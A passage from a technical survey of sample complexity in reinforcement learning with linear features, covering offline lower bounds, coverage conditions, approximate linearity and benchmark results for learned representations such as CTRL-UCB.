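| Ordinary state i, action 1 | eᵢ | special state |
| Ordinary state i, action 2 | e_{m+i} | ordinary state i |
| Special state, either action | (e₁ + … + e_m)/√m | special state |

Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where each gives a reward of 1 or −1 with a small mean ρ. The data contain every ordinary state-action pair equally often but never the special state.

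At the last step, every ordinary pair has value ρ, so by linearity the special state has value m · ρ/√m = √m ρ. One step earlier, action 1 leads from each ordinary state to the special state, so taking action 1 in an ordinary state has value √m ρ. By linearity, the special state's value at that step is √m times larger, or mρ, and its reward at that step makes up the difference. Over H steps, the special state's value grows to m^{H/2}ρ.

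The agent starts in the special state, where every policy has value 0 if ρ = 0 and value 1 if ρ = m^{−H/2}. The data differ between these two cases only in the average reward at the last step, and a learner needs about 1/ρ² = m^H samples to tell the averages apart. For d = 10 and H = 20, the nonzero ρ is about 10⁻⁷, so the learner needs about 10¹⁴ samples. In a linear MDP with the same coverage, the earlier rate of d³H⁴/ε² gives about 6 × 10⁸ samples for ε = ½.

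The bound also applies to finding a good policy. Wang and colleagues add a first step at which the agent either takes a sure reward of ½ or enters the hard example, so choosing well requires knowing whether the example is worth 0 or 1. A learner with a simulator can solve the problem easily by starting in the special state and averaging the returns.

The special state's features are incompatible with linear transitions. Action 1 leads from each of the m ordinary states to the next special state with probability 1. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' feature vectors for action 1, divided by √m. If transitions were linear, the special state would therefore lead to the next special state with probability √m, which exceeds 1.

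They also prevent errors from multiplying. Suppose the learner's estimate for the next special state is too high by e. In a linear MDP, the regression's correct answer is linear and averages the next values, so it is too high by at most e at any pair. Errors from different steps therefore add. In the hard example, the Bellman update is too high by e at action 1 in every ordinary state and in the special state. But a linear function that is too high by e at the ordinary pairs is too high by √m·e in the special state. Least-squares policy evaluation, which runs the usual backward regressions for a fixed policy, multiplies the error by √m in this way at every step. Wang and colleagues note that its estimate is unbiased but has variance exponential in H.

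### When exact data are not enough

With noiseless rewards, the learner could read ρ from the data. In discounted problems, however, even exact data can be insufficient. Suppose there is only one action. State 1 has feature ½ and leads to state 2, which has feature 1 and leads back to itself. Let γ = ½ and let w be the unknown weight, so the two states have values w/2 and w. By the Bellman equation, the reward in state 1 is w/2 − ½ · w = 0, whatever w is. A dataset from state 1 covers the only feature direction, but every sample has a reward of 0 and a move to state 2. Only the reward in state 2 depends on w, and the dataset doesn't include it.

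In general, a Bellman equation gives information about the weights only in the direction φ − γφ′, where φ′ is the next pair's feature vector. If features have length at most 1, φ′ can cancel the component of φ along a unit vector v whenever that component is at most γ in size. Only pairs whose features lie in a small cap around v or −v are certain to give information about that direction. The relevant direction is unknown in advance, and a high-dimensional ball has exponentially many such caps.

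Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, uses this idea to separate offline from online learning. The agent can take a sure reward of ½ or choose a vector a of length at most 1 with non-negative coordinates. The vector leads to a second state, where the agent chooses a vector again, with probability ⟨a, v⟩/γ, capped at 1. Otherwise the episode ends. The unit vector v is unknown, and there are two possible reward functions:

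- No vector ever earns a reward, so the optimal value of every a is 0.
- A vector earns ⟨a, v⟩ − γ when this is positive, so the optimal value of a is ⟨a, v⟩.

Both are linear in a. The best vector is v, which is worth either 0 or 1, so choosing wrongly between v and the sure reward loses ½. The two cases look identical in any dataset that has no vector a with ⟨a, v⟩ > γ.

Zanette lets an oracle that knows the whole class of problems design the dataset, as long as it does so before seeing any outcomes. The learner also observes exact rewards and transition probabilities. Even so, the dataset needs at least

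γ√d · (1/(2^{2.5}(1−γ)))^{(d−1)/2}

distinct vectors. For d = 10 and γ = 0.99 this is about 1.3 million. Zanette summarises the growth as roughly (1/(1−γ))^d, but the exponent in the explicit bound is only (d−1)/2. An online learner with the same exact feedback needs d + 1 policies. It tries the d coordinate vectors, works out v from the transition probabilities, and then plays v.

This example requires only q\*-realisability. If the dataset consists of individually chosen state-action pairs rather than pairs that policies visit, an exponential lower bound holds even under q^π-realisability. Neither difficulty arises in a linear MDP, where exact transition probabilities at d pairs with linearly independent features determine the transitions everywhere. With a finite horizon, exact feedback at dH pairs is also enough, because the learner can work backwards from the last step.

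### Data from states that no policy reaches

In these examples, the dataset lacks a state or action that matters. Bounded density ratios for every policy would rule that out, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such bounds are not enough either. In their example, the ratios are at most 16 and the values of all policies are linear in two features, but the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as S^{1/3}, where S is the number of states.

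In the three-step version, action 1 in the initial state leads to a reward of 3/8. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states, which lie among a large number of intermediate states. A planted state leads to X or Y, and an unplanted one to Z or Y. X pays 1 and Y pays 0. The MDP belongs to one of two families:

| Quantity | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
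| Probability of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Overall share of X, Y and Z in the data | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |

Action 2 is therefore worse than action 1 in the first family and better in the second. The data include planted and unplanted states in proportion to their numbers, but no rewards from Z. The condition on density ratios still holds, because no policy can reach an unplanted state or Z.

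The learner needs to know how often planted states lead to X. The initial transitions show which states are planted, but when there are many states, the learner rarely sees the same one again in a later transition. The overall shares of X, Y and Z don't help, because they are the same in both families. The proof shows that 5,000 samples are too few when there are 10¹⁵ states. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because data from irrelevant states obscure the information in the relevant ones. An online learner would only need to try both actions a few dozen times.

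A linear MDP cannot behave like this. All intermediate states have the same features, so linear transitions would give them the same next-state distribution. Completeness also fails, because in the second family the Bellman update of the first family's value function is 1/2 at planted states and 1/6 at unplanted ones, while a function of the features must take the same value at both.

Collecting the data with policies does not remove the barrier. Foster and colleagues stack several layers of planted and unplanted states so that policies reach Z with exponentially small probability. The number of samples must then grow polynomially with S, or exponentially with the bound on density ratios or the effective horizon. Their examples need random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, bounded density ratios and realisability are enough, because observing the next state once gives the exact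 Bellman equation at that state-action pair.

### What whole trajectories add

The dataset in these lower bounds consists of separate transitions. If the learner saw whole episodes instead, Foster and colleagues' problem would be easy, because the learner could count how many of the episodes that begin with action 2 reach X, without having to identify the intermediate state.

Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove that trajectories help in every q^π-realisable MDP when density ratios are bounded for all policies. Like SkippyEleanor, their method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. To estimate the value of an action before a skipped stretch, the learner regresses on

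the rewards up to the first state it does not skip, plus the estimated value of that state.

The average of this target is approximately linear in φ. A trajectory contains the whole stretch, however long, but separate transitions do not show which later rewards followed which action. In Foster and colleagues' example, both actions have the same effect in every intermediate state, so the learner skips all of them.

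To decide which states to skip, the learner considers every rule of a certain form. Each rule is defined by roughly 4d log log d + 16 weight vectors per step, which give an estimate of each state's range. For each rule, the learner computes the weight vectors that are consistent with the data and rejects the rule if their predictions differ too much on average. Because the density ratios are bounded, predictions that agree on the data also agree along the path of any policy. Among the remaining rules, the learner picks the one that gives the initial state the highest value.

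With C as the bound on density ratios, the theorem requires on the order of

C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε²

trajectories. For d = 10, H = 20, ε = 1 and C = 10, this is about 10¹⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tkachuk and colleagues do not know whether the rate is optimal, and they know of no efficient way to search over the rules. A single policy must have generated all the trajectories, which may be a problem if no one policy covers the state space well.

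Trajectory data do not help in general if only the evaluated policy has realisable values. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct examples where estimating that policy's value takes a number of trajectories exponential in H, even though there are only two actions, the class of candidate value functions is small and the policy's density ratios are of order H³.

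Their explanation uses a simplified model that merges all states the candidate functions cannot distinguish. Each merged state's transition probabilities are averages over its members, weighted by how often each member appears in the data. In Foster and colleagues' example, the merged intermediate state leads to Z with probability 3/8, although no policy reaches Z in the real process. Jia and colleagues show that coverage in the merged model determines the worst-case number of samples needed for policy evaluation. This coverage can be exponentially worse than coverage in the original MDP, even when a policy generated the data. They also show how to turn any hard example of this kind into one in which the learner sees whole trajectories.

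This is consistent with the positive result, which requires every memoryless policy to have linear values. Under that condition, the learner can identify states where actions do not matter. If only one policy has linear values, the data-collecting policy may behave very differently from it in the states the learner would skip.

### One covered policy under completeness

In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) gave the first guarantee for single-policy coverage under linear Bellman completeness. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and competes with any policy, provided the data cover that policy's average feature vector at each step.

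The difficulty is that completeness concerns the best next action, whereas pessimistic actor-critic methods evaluate particular policies. Golowich and Moitra connect the two by differentiation. Under completeness, the transition part of the update,

g(w) = E[maxₐ′ ⟨φ(s′, a′), w⟩],

is linear in φ(s, a) for every w. If w changes slightly, the best action at each next state stays the same, except where there are ties. The derivative of g is therefore the average next feature vector under the policy that is greedy for w. Differences of linear functions are linear, so this average is also linear in φ(s, a), and regressions that evaluate the greedy policy have correct linear answers. The policy that broke linearity in the earlier Example B chose different actions in two states with identical features, which a greedy linear policy would not do.

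Differentiation is less reliable when the inherent Bellman error ε_B is positive. Two functions can be within ε_B of each other and still have very different slopes. Golowich and Moitra add random noise of size σ to the weights before the policy picks its action, which smooths g and limits the error in its derivative to about ε_B/σ. But the noise also leads to worse actions and costs about σ. The best choice is σ = √ε_B, and the learned policy's loss is at most of order

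C · poly(d, H) · (√ε_B + 1/√n),

where C is the sum over steps of √(φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄) for the comparison policy. An inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 can thus contribute a loss of order 0.01, before the other factors. Online, the loss grows only in proportion to ε_B.

No offline algorithm can improve on the square root in general. The proof needs only two features, two steps and four actions. To see the idea, suppose the data show that the second feature has weight 1 but contain nothing about the weight of the first, which is 1 or −1. At the last step, the agent is in one of two states:

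| State | Features of action 1 | Features of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 1 − ε_B/2) | (−1, 1 + ε_B/2) |
| x′ | (1, 1 + ε_B/2) | (−1, 1 − ε_B/2) |

A policy that picks either action with probability ½ has average features (0, 1), which the data cover. A learner that maximises the known second feature gains only ε_B/2 from it but can lose about 1 through the first, so it should randomise here. The full proof adds a series of states in which the second feature differs between actions by up to about √ε_B. Neighbouring states in the series have nearly the same features, so the learner cannot switch abruptly from randomising to choosing the better action, and for some MDP in the class it loses order √ε_B.

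The comparison policy in this lower bound is not optimal. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss can be proportional to ε_B when the data cover an optimal policy.

### Knowing the values but not which action is safe

Many practical methods, such as Conservative Q-Learning, estimate Q⋆ directly instead of evaluating policies. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that such methods face a further obstacle. In their example, the learner may need arbitrarily many samples even though Q⋆ belongs to a known class of four functions, the Bellman update maps the class into itself, and the data cover the optimal policy well.

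At the first step, one of two actions has mean reward ½ + Δ and leads through a large group of states to s_B. The other has mean reward ½ and leads through another large group to s_A. In s_B, action z, which appears in the data, gives reward 1. In s_A, z gives 0, while one of two actions missing from the data gives 1 and the other gives −2. Both final states have optimal value 1, but the learner can safely obtain it only in s_B.

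To find out which first action leads to s_B, the learner can compare the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. It can also look for an intermediate state that appears both after a first action and before a final state, which takes about √S samples. If it does neither, it has to guess, and loses about ½ on average. This differs from ordinary problems, where confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ costs only Δ. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order min(√S, 1/Δ²)/ε for separate transitions. Whole trajectories do not remove the obstacle, because in a longer version the number required is of order

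min(2^H, √S, 1/Δ²)/ε,

divided by a polynomial in H.

The result is compatible with Golowich and Moitra's guarantee because linear completeness requires much more than closure of four functions. If two candidate functions disagree about which unseen action is good in s_A, their average gives both unseen actions −½ there. The average's best value is therefore 0 in s_A, but it is 1 in s_B. Its Bellman update then differs between the two groups of intermediate states, although all four functions assign those states the same value. The update is therefore not linear if the four functions serve as features.

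Liu and colleagues separate the learner's task into estimating Q⋆ and choosing a policy that is good under all remaining candidates. Suppose two candidates remain for a one-step problem:

| Action | Value under candidate 1 | Value under candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A method that follows the candidate with the lowest optimal value will choose x or y and may lose 1, whereas Liu and colleagues' algorithm chooses z and loses 0.01.

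Even this rule needs an extra condition to guarantee learning. They give three that make the choice of policy manageable:

- In every state, the best action is better than all others by a fixed gap.
- The value falls quickly enough as an action's features move away from those of the best action. This covers continuous actions, where a fixed gap is usually impossible.
- The objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy.

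The learner also has to control the estimation error. Bellman completeness is enough for this, as is a known function class that contains the density ratio of the optimal policy. Low Bellman rank, under which average Bellman errors have a low-dimensional form, also works, but it requires a stronger coverage condition and two independent samples from each data-collecting policy. Each of these three options can be combined with any of the conditions on the choice of policy. In the regularised case, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work.

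### Coverage in the fitted dynamics

Realisability of one policy's values is sometimes enough to evaluate that policy, depending on the data. The standard algorithm for discounted problems is LSTDQ, a least-squares form of temporal-difference learning. It looks for weights whose Bellman errors are uncorrelated with the features, by solving

Aθ = b, with A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] and b = E[φr],

where the averages are over the data and φ′ now uses the evaluated policy's action in the next state. Amortila and colleagues prove that, if A is invertible and n is large enough, the error in the policy's value is at most of order

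V_max/(1−γ) · √(C_φ/n),

up to a logarithm and terms that shrink faster. V_max is the largest possible value, and C_φ is a measure they call feature-dynamics coverage:

C_φ = (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹Σ(A⁻¹)ᵀφ₀,

where φ₀ is the policy's average feature vector at the first step.

To interpret this, let M be the matrix for which Mφ best predicts φ′ on the data in the least-squares sense. If the series converges, the discounted average feature vector in this fitted model is

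φ̃ = (1−γ)(φ₀ + γMφ₀ + γ²M²φ₀ + …),

and C_φ equals φ̃ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̃. The standard measure is φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄, where φ̄ is the discounted average in the real process. If completeness holds for the evaluated policy, the average next feature vector is exactly linear in φ, so φ̃ = φ̄ and the two measures agree. Without completeness, the fitted model may predict features that never occur.

In the earlier two-state example, the data show only a feature of ½ followed by a feature of 1. The fitted model therefore predicts that the feature doubles at every step, although in the real process it stays at 1 from then on. The two measures diverge as γ approaches ½:

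| γ | Standard coverage | Feature-dynamics coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 0.49 | 2.2 | 650 |
| 0.50 | 2.25 | infinite |

At γ = ½ the data contain no information about the value, as shown above, but the standard measure gives no sign of this.

The same calculation explains Wang, Foster and Kakade's lower bound. In their example, the fitted model multiplies the special state's feature vector by √(d/2) at every step, while the vector stays the same in the real process. By the last step, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is d in the real process but 2(d/2)^H in the fitted model, and the lower bound is of the same order as the fitted model's value. When the features only indicate which group a state belongs to, the fitted model is Jia and colleagues' merged model, and Amortila and colleagues recover a version of Jia and colleagues' coverage measure.

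### Which combinations are enough

The table shows whether polynomially many samples are enough to find a near-optimal policy when each condition holds exactly. In the last column, the covered policy is optimal. "Unsettled" means that the answer doesn't follow from any of the results above.

| Condition | Full feature coverage | Bounded density ratios for all policies | Single-policy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
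| Linear MDP | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | yes | yes | yes |
| q^π-realisability, whole trajectories | unsettled | yes | unsettled |
| q^π-realisability, separate transitions | no | no | no |
| q\*-realisability, separate transitions | no | no | no |
| Q⋆ in a finite class closed under the Bellman update | not applicable | yes | no, unless there is a value gap, curvature or regularisation |

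## When linearity is approximate or the features are learned

The guarantees so far assume that transitions, or at least value functions, are exactly linear in known features. In practice, a designer guesses the features or trains a neural network to produce them, so linearity holds only approximately. Learning may still be possible, depending on the size of the error, how one measures it, and the number of features.

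### Errors in the transition probabilities

Jin and colleagues call an MDP ζ-approximately linear if some measures μₕ and vectors θₕ satisfy

‖Pₕ(· | s, a) − ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(·)⟩‖ ≤ ζ and |rₕ(s, a) − ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩| ≤ ζ

for every state-action pair and step, where the first norm is total variation. They prove that LSVI-UCB then has extra regret of order ζdHT over T = KH steps, which is ζdH² per episode. For learning with a simulator, Yang and Wang prove that a total-variation error of ξ adds at most order Lξ/(1−γ)³ to the loss of phased parametric Q-learning, up to logarithms. The error changes an average next value by up to ξ/(1−γ), and the algorithm then magnifies it by L/(1−γ)², just as it magnifies sampling noise. More data does not reduce either term.

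The factor d in the online bound comes from the exploration bonus. Jin and colleagues raise the bonus multiplier in episode k to order (d + ζ√(kd))H, so the learner has to know ζ. In a direction that makes up 1/d of the data, the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about √(d/k). Multiplying this by the new ζ term adds about ζdH to the bonus, and this amount does not shrink as k grows.

A smaller multiplier is enough. The regression's prediction at φ is a weighted sum of the targets, with weights cᵢ = φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ. If each target's mean is off by at most ζH, the prediction is off by at most ζH Σ|cᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ|cᵢ| is at most √k times √(Σcᵢ²), and Σcᵢ² is at most φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The multiplier therefore needs only ζ√k·H to cover this error, and the extra regret falls to order ζ√d·HT.

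The table shows the extra loss for a model error of 0.001, with d = 10 and a horizon of 20 (γ = 0.95 with the simulator), ignoring constants and logarithms. No policy can earn more than 20, so a loss bound above 20 is vacuous. The last row is for a learner that knows a linear MDP within ζ of the true process and plans using that linear MDP.

| Setting | Extra loss | At an error of 0.001 | Bound is empty above |
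|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, L = 1 | Lξ/(1−γ)³ | 8 | 0.0025 |
| Simulator, L = 10 | Lξ/(1−γ)³ | 80 | 0.00025 |
| Online, as stated | ζdH² | 4 | 0.005 |
| Online, smaller multiplier | ζ√d·H² | 1.3 | 0.016 |
| Planning in a known nearby model | ζH² | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Total variation is a demanding measure when transitions are deterministic. If such a process has more than d distinct next states, ζ is at least ½ for every choice of d features. To see why, take N > d state-action pairs that lead to N different states. The table of probabilities from these pairs to these states is the N × N identity matrix. If ζ were below ½, the absolute differences between each row of the linear model's table and the same row of the identity would sum to less than 1. The model's table would then be invertible and have rank N, which is impossible because a model with d features has rank at most d.

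A weaker condition than closeness in total variation is enough for the proofs, because the algorithms use the transition model only to average value functions. If a model predicts a robot's next position wrongly by a millimetre, the total-variation error is 1, but the value of the predicted position may be almost right. This suggests assuming only that value functions are close to linear.

### The dispute over approximately linear values

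Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, argued that approximately linear values are not enough for sample-efficient learning. Their example is a binary tree with H levels, in which the two actions at a state lead deterministically to different states. One state at the last level gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0. For H = 20, the last level has 524,288 states, and a learner can find the reward only by trying them.

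The features are random unit vectors, one for each state, whose inner products with each other are at most δ in size. At each level, exactly one state lies on the path to the reward. The weight vector for that level is this state's feature vector, so the linear prediction is 1 at the correct state and within δ of 0 at all the others. The same idea works for every policy's action values. To find a policy within ½ of optimal, a learner needs at least order

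min(2^H, exp(dδ²/16))

episodes, even if it knows the transitions. This is exponential in H once δ exceeds a multiple of √(H/d). With δ = 0.1 and H = 20, the second term reaches 2²⁰ at about 22,000 features. By contrast, if Q⋆ is exactly linear and transitions are deterministic, earlier work cited by Du and colleagues needs only polynomially many samples.

The tree is also hard to learn if the linear model approximates each transition probability to within δ. Small errors in individual probabilities can add up to a large total error when there are a million next states. Du and colleagues note that closeness in total variation does allow learning with polynomially many samples.

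Two replies from the same year changed the target. Van Roy and Dong connected the problem to the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep meeting actions whose values it cannot determine from its earlier observations. Lattimore and colleagues reduced the problem to a single step without noise. The learner has many actions, whose rewards are within ε of a linear function of d features, and must find one whose reward is within δ of the best.

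Some feature sets make this hard when δ is close to ε. If the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, a reward of 1 at one action and 0 elsewhere is almost linear, so the learner sees only zeros until it tries the right action. The number of queries is then at least

½ exp((d−1)ε²/(8δ²)).

But a modest number of queries is enough for any feature set if the learner accepts a loss slightly above 2ε(1 + √(2d)). It can use the experimental design described earlier, which magnifies errors at the sampled actions by at most √(2d). The departure from linearity counts as such an error, so the design limits its effect too. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the two results give:

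| Accepted loss δ | Queries |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | at least 2 × 10¹³ for some feature sets |
| 0.005 | at least 74 for some feature sets |
| 0.092 | at most about 7,700 for every feature set |

The bounds leave a gap between the last two rows, but both place the transition at a loss of order ε√d. They are also consistent with the result of Du and colleagues, who kept the target at ½ and let the approximation error exceed √(H/d). *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) also concludes that the same features can be sufficient for one accuracy requirement but not for another. The lower bound is not a practical concern for small d, because with ten features it stays below two queries.

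In full MDPs with a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues' policy iteration returns a policy that is suboptimal by order ε√d/(1−γ)² if the action values of every policy are within ε of linear. A total-variation error of ξ makes these values linear to within about ξ/(1−γ), so the suboptimality is at most order ξ√d/(1−γ)³. This is Yang and Wang's bound with √d in place of L. For an arbitrary finite feature set, Yang and Wang's method of choosing d state-action pairs guarantees only that L is at most d, so sampling a few more pairs improves the worst-case factor from d to √d.

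The factor √d does not appear in ordinary prediction. Lattimore and colleagues point out that least squares on n random examples has an average squared error of order d/n + ε² on new examples from the same distribution. A learner that maximises its estimates, however, chooses actions with high predictions, which may be those where the error is largest. A low average error on test data therefore does not show that the features are good enough for control.

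### Choosing from a long list of features

A designer who is unsure which features matter could include every plausible one. Extra features keep linear transitions linear and may reduce the approximation error. But going from 10 to 1,000 features raises √d tenfold, so the error has to fall by more than a factor of ten to improve the guarantee. The bound on the number of episodes LSVI-UCB needs also grows with d³, so using 10,000 features when 10 would do raises that bound by a factor of 10⁹.

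Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, showed that a learner can avoid most of this difficulty. In a k-sparse linear MDP, the rewards and transitions are linear in an unknown subset of k of the d features. Their algorithm, POEM, finds an ε-optimal policy with a number of samples polynomial in k, H, the number of actions, 1/ε and log d, and its running time is polynomial in d. Earlier efficient methods relied on assumptions that removed the need to explore. *Online Sparse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, assumes the learner is given a policy that already covers the features well.

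In supervised learning, the standard tool for this problem is the Lasso, a regression that limits the sum of the absolute weights to favour solutions with few large weights. Reinforcement learning is harder because the learner needs data from the whole environment to identify the right features, but needs the right features to explore efficiently. The usual remedy is to alternate between identifying features and exploring, but in this problem each estimate must use only a few features, and finding the best such estimate is probably computationally intractable.

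POEM instead builds a policy cover one step at a time. A policy cover is a small set of policies that together visit nearly every state in proportion to how often any policy could reach it. To find these policies, Golowich and colleagues introduce an emulator, a short list of estimated transitions with nonnegative probabilities. The emulator gives approximately correct averages for the value functions that exploration requires, without describing the whole transition model, which may have infinitely many parameters. The learner computes the emulator by convex optimisation, then repeatedly adds the policy that reaches the most uncovered states. The guarantee requires the designer's list of candidate features to include all k relevant ones.

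### Training a network to produce the features

A learner can also train a neural network to produce φ, which makes the problem a low-rank MDP. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* argues that two conditions in the definition of a linear MDP are then hard to enforce. The first is the norm condition from earlier, which limits the length of ∫f dμ for every function f with |f| ≤ 1. Evaluating the integral for a single f may require a sum over all states, and finding the worst f is an optimisation over functions. The second is that the transition probabilities from each state-action pair must add up to 1. Dividing φ(s, a) by their sum would ensure this, but the learner would have to recompute the sum for every action it considers and at every training step.

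The paper's solution to the first problem is to write

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), p(s′)μ(s′)⟩,

where p is a fixed probability distribution over all states. By Jensen's inequality, the squared length of the integral is at most the average of ‖μ(s′)‖² under p. The learner can estimate this average from samples and add it to the training loss as a penalty, or limit it with a bounded output layer.

This is stricter than the original condition and excludes some ordinary tabular problems. In the earlier example of two states that each lead back to themselves, tabular features and a uniform p give μ the values (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the average squared length is 4, which exceeds the limit of d = 2. Once training ends and φ is fixed, the ellipsoid rescaling described earlier ensures the original condition for any valid linear model, so the norm problem is serious only while the features are still changing.

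The paper learns φ and μ by noise-contrastive estimation. For each observed transition, the learner draws several false next states from a noise distribution and trains the network to identify the real one. If the noise distribution is p, the score of a candidate s′ is φ(s, a)ᵀμ(s′), and the model assigns each candidate a probability proportional to its score. If the real state scores 3 and three false ones score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the real state gets probability 3/5. As the number of false states grows, the result approaches the maximum-likelihood fit, and the method never has to compute an integral over states.

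In the ranking method just described, the training objective cannot determine the length of φ(s, a), because doubling φ(s, a) doubles every score for that pair and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The best fit therefore does not automatically give probabilities that add up to 1, contrary to the paper's claim. The paper also offers, as a numerical aid, a penalty that pushes the average score under p towards 1, but without such a constraint the learned features need not define a linear MDP.

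The online algorithm, CTRL-UCB, has a sample bound of d⁴A²/((1−γ)⁵ε²), assuming that the true model belongs to a finite class and that the number of false states tends to infinity.

### Benchmark results for learned features

The paper tested CTRL-UCB on ten tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 200,000 environment steps and four random seeds per task. The network that produces φ trains only on the contrastive loss. A separate part, the head, computes action values from φ and is either linear or a network with two layers. The main comparison is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns action values directly from raw states and actions. The SAC scores come from an earlier benchmark study. The table gives average scores on five of the tasks:

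| Task | CTRL-UCB, linear head | CTRL-UCB, two-layer head | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,667 | 4,889 | 4,001 |
| Ant | 3,033 | 1,807 | 2,013 |
| Hopper | 775 | 2,911 | 1,816 |
| Walker | 1,671 | 3,241 | 2,216 |
| Humanoid | 1,166 | 1,606 | 1,794 |

The two-layer version scored higher than SAC on six of the ten tasks and tied with it on one. Scores varied widely between seeds, with a reported spread of ±1,488 for the two-layer version on Ant.

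CTRL-UCB with a two-layer head beat SAC on all six tasks tested from the DeepMind Control Suite. The largest gains were on tasks where SAC rarely found rewards, such as hopping (162 against 29) and a walking task with sparse rewards (697 against 312). Part of the improvement over smaller baselines may come from network size, since adding a third layer to SAC's value network raised its score on the cheetah task from 222 to 595. CTRL-UCB scored 679 on that task with a two-layer head on top of its feature network.

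On the sparse walking task, the exploration bonus raised the score from 118 without it to 697 at the highest setting. On the ordinary cheetah task, the corresponding scores were 657 and 679, and an intermediate setting gave 616. These results support √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as a practical signal of novelty. They do not test optimism as the theory describes it, because the proof also requires the learner to choose some actions uniformly at random, and the learner did not do this in the main results.

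For offline learning, CTRL-LCB subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it. It had the best score on four of nine locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark and beat Conservative Q-Learning on five. It also used a separate method to keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, so the scores do not show how much the uncertainty penalty contributed.

### Why good scores are not evidence of linearity

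The comparison between the linear and two-layer heads is the closest these experiments come to testing the linear assumption. If rewards and transitions were linear in the learned φ, a linear head could represent every policy's action values. But the linear head scored below the two-layer head on eight of the ten MuJoCo tasks and above it only on Ant.

The exploration bonus was set to zero in all the MuJoCo experiments, so, contrary to the paper's suggestion, the results on Hopper and Humanoid cannot be due to the linear head failing to represent it. One possible explanation is that SAC-style training adds a term for the policy's randomness, which need not be linear in φ. Another is that the rewards are not linear in φ, since the contrastive loss uses only next states. The transitions may also be far from linear.

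The MuJoCo tasks are far from linear in total variation. MuJoCo computes the next state deterministically, and there are far more possible next states than the 2,048 features in these experiments, so ζ is at least ½ by the rank argument above. With γ = 0.99 and 2,048 features, a bound of ξ√d/(1−γ)³ is informative only if ξ is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The theorems therefore cannot explain the scores. The learned features may still make the relevant value functions nearly linear, but the experiments did not measure this.

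The paper shows learned transitions directly only in a heatmap for a small maze, where the agent's next position is its intended position plus Gaussian noise. The predicted probability concentrates around the correct position, which shows that contrastive training can capture simple dynamics. But the guarantees require a bound on the largest error over all state-action pairs, and a heatmap of one transition can't provide it.

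### Variance weighting in deep networks

Kitamura and colleagues adapted only one component of a linear-MDP algorithm, their variance-weighted regression, for use with deep Q-networks (DQN) and a regularised variant, Munchausen DQN. The regression has a near-optimal sample bound when a simulator is available. Both DQN methods train a network to predict action values by minimising squared errors. The adapted version, Deep Variance Weighting, trains a second network to predict the variance of the targets and gives noisy transitions less weight, within limits that prevent extreme weights.

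In their first deep-learning test, Kitamura and colleagues removed the need to explore by giving the learner 3 or 10 sampled next states for every state-action pair. The 20 random gridworlds, each run with three seeds, were small enough to compute the true variances. The learned weights consistently brought the policy closer to optimal than equal weights did, and performed about as well as weights based on the true variances. In the second test, on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the method improved both DQN variants in almost all games over five seeds. The learners explored by occasionally taking random actions, which the paper's theory does not cover.

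Neither test requires the environment to be a linear MDP, so the results support the weighting method but not the assumption behind its proof. The method may also work differently from how the theory describes. The second network learns from the squared difference between a target and an earlier prediction, which on average equals the target's variance plus the square of the prediction's error. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so the method would give less weight to transitions that the network has not yet learned to predict.
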